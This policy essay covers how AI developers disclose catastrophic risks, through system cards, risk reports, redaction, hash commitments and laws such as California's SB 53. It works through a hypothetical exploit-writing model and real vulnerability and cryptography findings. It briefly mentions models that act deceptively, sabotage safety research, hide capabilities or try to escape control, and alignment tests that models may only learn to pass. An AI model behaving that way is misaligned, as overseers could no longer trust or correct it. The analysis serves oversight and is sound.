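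Anthropic concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, and it publishes enough evidence for readers to disagree. In one exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. This is some evidence that the model can stand in for scarce expertise. Anthropic counters that the model lacks original ideas, has poor strategic judgement and tends to make mistakes that only experts notice. Five teams are too few to settle the matter, and the specialists weren't necessarily world-leading. A reader could still reasonably use this evidence to place the model nearer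 the threshold than Anthropic does.

### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

A system card describes one model, while Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models and their safeguards at once. Anthropic intends these reports to explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

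Kestrel's system card would report that 60 of the 200 attacks worked. A risk report would add that the company's engineers were using the version without safeguards, and would discuss how well the company was monitoring them. A safety case might argue that this use was safe because nobody else could reach that version and because the company would notice if an engineer misused it. The developer would have to support both claims, and a critic could defeat the argument by refuting either.

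In practice the forms overlap. In its August risk report, Anthropic uses eight numbered claims, as in a safety case, to argue that the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) is low. It then sets out the argument's limitations. A report in this form can still fail to persuade. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on that subject.

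Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that developers should publish the evidence for and against danger instead of a case for safety. The report would include incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and any risk the company lacks the information to rule out. It wouldn't have to estimate the level of risk.

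Greenblatt's main worry about safety cases is their effect on the people who write them. A researcher whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons that it is, and a company that would release the model anyway will want the argument to look good. Greenblatt also doubts that companies will write serious safety cases about the risks that worry him most. He thinks evidence would help experts more than a company's verdict, since they disagree so much about those risks. He also thinks it isn't enough to check whether a company followed its own safety policy, because he considers current policies extremely weak and vague.

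Developers should arguably bear the burden of proof. If a safety case required a success rate below 1%, Kestrel's 50 failures would not be enough to show it, and the developer would have failed to make its case. A risk report would present the same result as a lack of evidence that Kestrel was dangerous, which sounds like permission to go ahead. That would benefit a company that avoided looking for bad news.

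Greenblatt raises this objection himself and agrees that the burden belongs with developers. But he expects that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that exposing a bad one wouldn't be enough to provoke strong action. A commenter on his essay doubted that a new label would make employees franker about extreme dangers. That is a fair criticism of the label, but Greenblatt also wants outsiders without a financial conflict to review the report and its redactions. He suggests developers could include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it. This seems better than choosing between the two, because the developer would still have to show that its model was safe, and readers would also have the evidence that didn't fit the safety case.

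Greenblatt also opposes tying these reports to release dates. Companies are already in a hurry before a release, so staff would rush any document that could delay it. He thinks most of the risk probably comes from models used inside the company. A report on release day would cover those models late, or never if the company doesn't release them. He prefers a report about every three months, with an additional requirement for internal models that are far ahead of the public ones.

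One advantage of tying reports to releases is that anyone can see when a company has released a model without a system card, as people did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A report published on a fixed schedule can also miss a model almost entirely. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of July 15, but the company released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and a successor on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Greenblatt accepts that periodic reports rely on evidence about one model to judge the next, which works only while progress is fairly gradual and safeguards have some margin to spare. Anthropic publishes both periodic risk reports and system cards, and each card explains what has changed since the last risk report. Other developers probably need to do the same for models that change every ten weeks.

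### Evidence that others can use

The claims in any risk report must be precise enough that evidence could show them to be wrong. If someone reran the virology test and got 0.30, Anthropic's figure of 0.58 would be in doubt. In the same card, Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but it is much harder to think of an observation that would show whether "low" was correct.

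Cotra finds claims of this second kind too imprecise to verify. She also thinks talk of auditing and verification is premature, because the field lacks settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at those tests. She therefore thinks companies and outside investigators should concentrate first on producing new evidence.

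Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence as well as the conclusions. Competitors could learn from it, outside scientists could help set standards, and everyone could judge whether an evaluator had done a good job. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately, so their researchers read rivals' system cards and risk reports to learn how rivals train and monitor models. Cotra, who often talks to these researchers, reports that the documents usually lack the practical detail that would make them more helpful. More detail could therefore make models safer even if the public never read it.

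Even METR's report on the Hugging Face incident left out its prompts and code, though it had an appendix on its methods. Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. This is a good standard for a risk report, and a much more demanding one than length.

### Scoring disclosure

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts, gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Reed and colleagues applied it to the 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all came out before the standard. For most tests, two analysts graded the reporting separately, and the three authors then settled disagreements together. They also invited the companies to object.

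Google at least partly met no more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and Anthropic no more than 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. A report combining the best practice from all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each company could have improved by copying the others. But every company left out some of the details a sceptical reader needs most: an example question, a full account of elicitation, and the specific results that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

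*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a much broader measure, scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, and the rest cover the model itself, its release and its effects. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta were in the middle.

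The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Many of the indicators changed in between, so part of the fall may reflect the new indicators, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. Most companies reported many evaluations but said little about how they ran them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of a model's score came from training on the answers.

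IBM's 95 doesn't mean its Granite model is safer than Anthropic's Claude. Much of the score is for information that has little to do with catastrophic risk, and even on the risk indicators, a company earns points for describing its risks and safeguards, however bad they are. If Kestrel's guarded version produced working attacks for 150 of the 200 flaws and the developer documented this perfectly, the report would deserve full marks even though the model would be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe, because a report can satisfy it even when the tests and conclusions are badly flawed, as long as readers have the information to see the flaws.

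Low scores are more informative, at least about what the public doesn't know. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or any steps to reduce them. Outsiders could not have assessed the models' safety from what the companies had published.

A score also can't reflect what a developer has left out without saying so, or hasn't noticed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The filters must have been off by September 2025, several months before the company published its February report. Someone grading that report for detail could have given it excellent marks while the filters were off.

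## What is unsafe to publish

The best evidence that a model has a dangerous dual-use capability is often a sample of its harmful output. Kestrel's developer could prove that the model can attack water-treatment plants by publishing the two attacks that worked. A security engineer could confirm the claim by running them on a test system, but an attacker could use them to cut off a city's water. Carmakers don't have this problem when they release crash-test films, because the films don't help anyone cause a crash.

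*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of the types of hazard it lists apply to Kestrel. The code for a working attack is a data hazard. The general knowledge that a certain kind of control system has a weakness is an idea hazard, because a skilled attacker could work out the rest. Even mentioning water plants could be an attention hazard, since it might draw attackers to a target whose weaknesses experts already knew about.

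Deleting the code from the system card removes only the data hazard. Omitting any mention of the water plants, as Kestrel's developer did, also removes the other hazards, but then the plants' operators get no warning from the card.

### Why developers withhold information

Besides danger, a developer might withhold information to protect its own security. A thief could use an exact description of how it monitors the unguarded Kestrel to avoid being noticed. The developer may also want to protect trade secrets, such as the elicitation tools that got 60 working attacks out of the model, because a competitor could use them to build a better product. Or it may want to avoid embarrassment, for example if the monitoring was switched off for a month and nobody noticed.

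The public has good reason to accept secrecy about the attacks and the monitoring, and some reason to accept it about the tools. It has no reason to accept secrecy about the month without monitoring, which is the sort of thing oversight is supposed to find. But readers can't tell what a blacked-out paragraph contains, and the developer that blacked it out also writes the explanation.

The grounds also overlap. The monitoring failure is embarrassing, but a thief could also exploit it if the developer hasn't fixed its cause. The developer could then truthfully cite security without mentioning that it was also glad to keep the failure quiet. Calling something an information hazard doesn't settle which ground applies, because the term is very broad. The Alignment Forum's page *Information Hazards* lists "embarrassment hazard" among Bostrom's types.

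Outsiders have some clues about whether a developer is withholding information because it is dangerous. The details of a flaw are often less dangerous once it has been fixed, so a developer that still withholds them years after everyone installed the fix probably has another reason. Totals and error rates are much less useful to an attacker than methods are, so danger is a poor excuse for withholding even the number of attempts in a test. Better still, someone who doesn't work for the developer could read the unredacted original and report whether the stated reason is true. State laws limit the grounds for redaction, and outside evaluators negotiate their own rules, but in both cases the public can't see the missing text.

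### Disclosing to fewer people, or later

A developer doesn't have to choose between telling everyone and telling no one. It can use several kinds of partial disclosure, and each asks the public to trust somebody about something:

| Method | Who learns the details | What the public takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice to a software maker | The maker, and anyone who helped check the flaw | That the flaw is real and the developer reported it promptly |
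| Delayed release | Everyone, eventually | Until the release, the whole claim; afterwards, that the delay was necessary |
| Access for vetted researchers | People whom a gatekeeper approves | That the gatekeeper admits critics and the researchers can speak freely |
| Confidential report to government | Selected officials | That the report is complete and the officials act on it |
| Published hash | Nobody, until the developer reveals the text | That the text is true and the developer hasn't left out other findings |

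Private notice and delayed release usually go together in software security. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker, waits while the maker writes a fix, and publishes the details after users have had time to install it or a deadline has passed. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. This approach depends on someone being able to fix the flaw. The human immune system can't be updated like software, so a biological finding may stay dangerous indefinitely and have no obvious release date.

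A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Anyone who applies the formula to the same file gets the same string, but changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different one. No one knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find a second file that produces the same string.

Suppose that in March Kestrel's developer writes a memo, m, describing the water-plant attacks. It adds some random characters, r, and publishes only the hash:

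h = H(m, r)

The random characters stop outsiders from guessing a short memo and hashing the guess to check it. In September, after the plants have fixed the flaws, the developer publishes m and r. Readers then compute H(m, r), and if the result matches the earlier string, they know the developer had written the memo by March.

Readers don't know that the memo is accurate. A dishonest developer could also have published hashes of ten contradictory memos in March and revealed only the one that turned out well. Readers can guard against this if they can see every hash the developer has published, including those it never explains.

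Anthropic keeps a public ledger of this kind for the software flaws its models find. Its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), last updated on November 2, lists 7,349 hashes, one for each finding. Readers see only the hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers. Readers can then also see how severe the flaw is, and when the disclosure window closes, they learn which software it affects. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list.

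The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes the dates from its own records and warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A sceptical reader can therefore be sure only that a finding existed by the day someone outside the company saved a copy of its hash.

### Managed access to a biological study

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that this software often missed. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

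Before publishing, the researchers worked privately for months with developers of screening software, who improved their products. On average, the improved software caught about 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to remain harmful. In software security, the researchers might then have published everything, but here some dangerous versions could still get through, and the full data would have helped people find them.

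The researchers therefore published the general findings and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit. It checks who is asking for the material and why, and sorts the material into tiers by hazard. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of full publication. Ordinary readers have to trust the 97% figure, but a qualified scientist who doubts it can apply for the data, and Microsoft doesn't decide on the application. This is an advantage over letting a developer choose its own evaluators, who may worry about losing access if they are too critical. The public still depends on the nonprofit to approve applicants who might embarrass the researchers.

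### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos

Anthropic decided for itself who could use Claude Mythos Preview, the model that did best on ExploitGym. It kept the model from general release and gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. It published benchmark results, including 83.1% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to exploit real software flaws. Its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

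Anthropic's most alarming claim was much harder to check. The company announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave technical details for only a few, explaining that more than 99% were still unpatched and that describing those would have been irresponsible.

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* criticized the 244-page system card for omitting a count of new flaws, a breakdown by severity and a false-positive rate. Some of the blog's demands were unreasonable, because a list of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers. But a false-positive rate would have been almost useless to them, and without one readers couldn't tell how many of the thousands of apparent flaws Anthropic found were real. Anthropic may not have had a reliable rate yet, since people had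 to check the findings one by one, but it could have explained that in the card.

The dashboard later supplied much of what was missing. By November 2, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. It had sent 3,225 of those without the firms' check and acknowledges that they may include false positives. Maintainers had patched 629, as far as Anthropic knew.

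These figures make the original claim much more believable, although Anthropic engaged the firms and compiled the totals. The best support comes from the software makers. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla had little reason to fix flaws that didn't exist. Readers can also check some of the other findings in public security advisories.

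Anthropic still withholds most of the details because publishing them would be dangerous. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. That danger doesn't explain why Anthropic hadn't yet told maintainers about many flaws that it or the firms had confirmed, which Anthropic attributes to a lack of capacity. So a developer can fail to disclose something important because nobody has had time to write the report, and an outsider might easily mistake that for concealment.

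Anthropic published more when it used Mythos Preview to study cryptography. In July it described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) pointed out that neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little immediate danger. Outside experts had been able to look for weaknesses in HAWK since 2022. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, which gave them time to check the mathematics before it became public. They withdrew the scheme 17 hours after publication, according to a newsletter from the security vendor Qtonic Quantum, and the published attack let everyone else see why.

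### The lattice results

On November 16, 2026, Anthropic privately shared some larger results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers. The results concerned lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers. Over the next two weeks, people on social media spread false claims that RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, had been broken. Martin (2026) described the rumours and what followed in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers, one with a new attack and three with results that support the security of lattice systems.

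The attack was serious as mathematics and harmless in practice, and readers could find out why from the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The systems that Anthropic studied are built from structured blocks. If n is the size of a block and the number of blocks, k, stays fixed, the time a quantum computer needs for the attack grows as

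n^O(log n)

This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the time from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas time that grew as 2^n would rise from 2^256 to 2^512. But the constants are so large that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two US standards the group examined. Those standards also keep n at 256 and become stronger by increasing k, so the slow growth in n doesn't directly provide a way to break them.

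The group expects others to improve the attack but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever matter in practice. It still advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources. On December 3, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Any cryptographer can check that conclusion against the papers and the group's estimates, and Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

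The group also asked AI companies to share which attacks they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had put into each. Companies rarely publish failed attacks, but cryptographers could use them to judge which systems deserve more confidence. As with Kestrel's 50 failures, readers would need to know how hard the attacker had tried.

### The findings that stayed secret

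On December 2, between the papers and NIST's statement, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. They didn't name the systems, and *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice research.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery of an encryption threat was new and valid, and concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum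 computers.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed part of the story in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The private talks had begun in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The public therefore waited months for a vague warning about these findings, whereas Anthropic published the lattice results in full two weeks after sharing them with the review group.

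The danger probably justifies much of the difference. An attack on systems that people use every day could do harm long before they replace those systems, and they can start replacing them without knowing how the attack works. But the warning itself gave outsiders clues. An idea hazard is hard to contain once officials have confirmed that there is something to find, and outsiders began guessing which algorithms were affected, partly by studying which ones the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to remove. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of these guesses.

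The secrecy also made it hard to know how quickly to act. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, while Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems. The companies and Britain all had inside knowledge, and a hospital planning its own upgrade couldn't tell which timeline to copy. Soghoian, a privacy and security expert, worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and break important systems. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Meanwhile, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

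NIST's statement was little help in working out which algorithms the secret findings might affect, because NIST didn't name any. Soghoian notes that its expression of confidence appears to cover only the research that Anthropic had published. The experts who know which algorithms are affected are, as Soghoian understands it, sworn to secrecy, so they can't correct wrong guesses.

Confidential reporting got the findings to people who could understand them and warn others. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so a weakness that endangers the public could be useful to its own spies. Soghoian asks whether the agency knew about these weaknesses before the companies did. No public evidence shows that it did, and only people with access to classified information could answer. The agency's dealings with the companies are also in dispute. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration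 asked the companies to pause this research, while *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) covers the agency's pushback against such reports.

Each company could at least have hashed a dated memo about its discovery and published the hash, so that people could later establish who knew what, and when. A lone hash labelled "cryptography" might have attracted attention, but Anthropic already had a public ledger with thousands of unlabelled entries, and a codebreaker would have learned nothing from one more.

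## Laws that require developers to publish

Until 2026, no US law required AI developers to publish anything about their models' catastrophic risks, though some had promised to. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1 of that year, turned some of those promises into legal duties. New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed related laws. These laws mostly require developers to publish their own safety rules but let them decide how strict the rules are.

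### Trust but verify

California's legislature had first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, introduced in 2024 by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, required outside audits, and created a state board to oversee the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it could give the public a false sense of security and that regulation needed a firmer basis in evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the focus on transparency in later state bills partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

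After the veto, Newsom asked experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment to study the question. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls its approach "trust but verify". It argues that developers understand their own models best, so the state should draw on their expertise and require them to publish what they know. But it adds that developers also have commercial reasons to play down risks, so independent people should check their claims. The report calls transparency "often insufficient" without these checks.

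Much of their evidence comes from other industries. By the 1950s, outside researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Cigarette companies confirmed the harm in their own research while paying for public statements that emphasised uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one line on each packet, warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning. Lawsuits eventually exposed what they had known, and a 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200–240 billion over its first 25 years.

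Energy companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such forecasts as uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment could have given governments this evidence when they needed it.

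They argue that the history of the internet shows the harm of acting late. In 1988, a graduate student who wanted to count the machines on the internet released a program that compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The student was convicted, but the weaknesses remained because engineers had built the network for a small community whose members trusted each other.

The tobacco and energy cases are good evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure, but weaker evidence that compulsory publication works, because nobody made those companies publish their research at the time. Outside scientists could also study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, whereas nobody outside Kestrel's developer can study the unguarded model. The report's success stories are pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, and none depends mainly on disclosure. Regulators evaluate a pesticide's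 toxicity, building codes set the height of a stair, and carmakers have had to fit seat belts since 1968. The report warns against pushing these comparisons too far, since AI companies may have different motives and software, unlike a building, crosses borders easily. Still, the history it describes supports going well beyond publication.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's next bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), followed the report's advice on transparency more closely than its advice on verification. The law sets a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and outsiders can't easily tell which models have crossed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, used estimates and counted only three such models in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That is probably too few,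 since Anthropic has also prepared documents to comply with the law.

Every frontier developer must publish some basic facts with each new model, such as its intended uses and how to contact the company, and large developers must do much more. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that published nothing would break the law but face no fine under it.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risk from models used internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

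When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can include all this in a system card. The deadline is the model's release, which is a clear improvement on the voluntary commitments. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 about six weeks late, which would have been illegal if SB 53 had been in force and xAI had counted as a large developer. Calling a model "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would not avoid the requirement, because the law counts making a model available to outsiders as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

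Large developers send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't request them, and the agency must restrict them to staff who need to know. From January 2027, Cal OES will publish anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents that developers have to report to it, but the law doesn't require even totals for the internal-use summaries. The clause that lets officials pass reports to the legislature and other agencies doesn't mention these summaries either.

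SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request the unredacted copies, but SB 53 has no similar provision.

**Whistleblowers.** SB 53 protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who uses the unguarded Kestrel to write code, and notices that nobody is monitoring it, probably wouldn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a breach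 of SB 53, but neither law might cover a report of a danger that breaks no law. Late amendments also removed contractors from SB 53's protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that such changes had narrowed eligibility.

**False statements and fines.** Besides the ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk, large developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The law doesn't define what counts as a single violation.

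### Rules that the developer writes

Some of these duties, such as publishing on time and reporting incidents, are the same for every large developer. But SB 53 mostly lets each company decide the central question, how much danger is acceptable, and then holds the company to its decision. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Johnston told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

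Suppose Kestrel's developer writes in its framework that it won't release a model that can exploit more than 5% of known flaws with its safeguards on. Kestrel exploits 8 in 200, or 4%, so the developer can release it. If a later test before release finds 40 in 200, or 20%, releasing it would be illegal. A rival's framework promises only "appropriate safeguards". That rival could release a model that exploits half of the flaws, and the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the safeguards weren't appropriate. The company with the more precise promise takes on more legal risk, although its customers and the public have more reason to trust it.

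A developer can also rewrite a clause before it becomes inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. This is better than before 2026, when a company could drop a promise without explaining why, but the law sets no minimum standard for the new version.

### The audit requirement that disappeared

For about two months in 2025, SB 53 included some of the missing verification, in the form of annual independent audits starting in 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the amendment in its July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), arguing that companies shouldn't mark their own work any more than students should mark their own exams. The committee knew that few qualified auditors existed, so it allowed more than four years for the auditing industry to grow. It also argued that government should encourage useful markets that wouldn't develop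 by themselves.

A developer would have had to give auditors all the information they needed to determine whether it had followed its published safety rules and whether those rules were clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about its safety practices. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" might well have been too vague. The developer would have kept the full audit report and sent the Attorney General a short summary. Auditors who broke the rules could have been fined too.

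By September, the bill no longer included the audits. In its analysis of the revised bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed them first among the provisions narrowed or removed "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups still opposed the bill, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. Anthropic supported it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

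The final law requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors and to disclose how far they were involved with each model. A company could presumably comply by reporting that they weren't involved at all. The missing audit clause can't explain any failure of verification in 2026, because the audits wouldn't have started for another three years. They wouldn't have tested whether a company's chosen level of risk was safe, but they would have given someone outside the company a legal right to the evidence.

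### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required independent audits and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. By the final version, the audit requirement and whistleblower protections had been removed, and the maximum fines had fallen to $1 million and $3 million. New York did keep a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

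According to CSIS, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo third-party review, while New York and California only require them to disclose whether they used it. Illinois is therefore the first of the three states to make the "verify" half of the California Report a legal duty for developers.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations used in training, a tenth of California's threshold, and the EU's AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous enough. The Act describes these duties briefly, and a code of practice fills in the details. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the Act still binds companies that don't sign. Companies that do sign must have outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company can't find suitable evaluators. A company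 might be able to use the second exception to avoid outside evaluation.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Safety framework; risk summaries for each new model | Safety framework; whether outsiders assessed the risk | Safety framework | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to manage risk |
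| What officials also get | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | Incident reports | Incident reports | Fuller framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Independent check | Optional | Optional | Required | Required by the code, with exceptions |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Probably not yet | Yes, though signing the code is voluntary |

Illinois had enacted SB 315 by October 2026, but the state's laws normally take effect no earlier than January 1 of the following year. The EU's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

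The EU gives officials more information than it gives the public. A company that has signed the code sends the AI Office a detailed report on a model and may publish only a summary, or nothing if publication isn't needed to manage the risk. In California, officials and the public see the same system card, and the main extra information officials routinely get is another summary. The European arrangement better suits Kestrel's water-plant attacks, which officials should know about and the public shouldn't be able to copy, but it leaves outside scientists with less to criticise.

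The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House later asked Congress for a national law that would regulate AI lightly and override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Bommasani and colleagues describe a similar case in tobacco regulation, where weaker federal rules blocked stronger state ones.

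### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. These safeguards are meant to protect against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

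The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards whenever a model had a "high" cybersecurity rating. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when that rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and explained its reading in the system card it published with the model.

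If the Midas Project's reading is right, the case is fairly simple, because the rating is public and OpenAI doesn't appear to have claimed that it used the safeguards. If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on how autonomous the model was, which OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's assessment, but leading a benchmark doesn't prove that a model can work independently for as long as OpenAI had in mind.

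Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had failed to follow its plan. Whoever is right about the wording, the strongest criticism is that OpenAI knew what rating it was giving the model and could have clarified the framework before the release. Instead, it announced its interpretation when the stricter reading would have applied.

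SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith wouldn't necessarily protect OpenAI. The exception covers what a company says about its compliance, but the law has no matching exception for failing to comply. A court could therefore find that OpenAI's public statements were honest but that it had still broken its framework.

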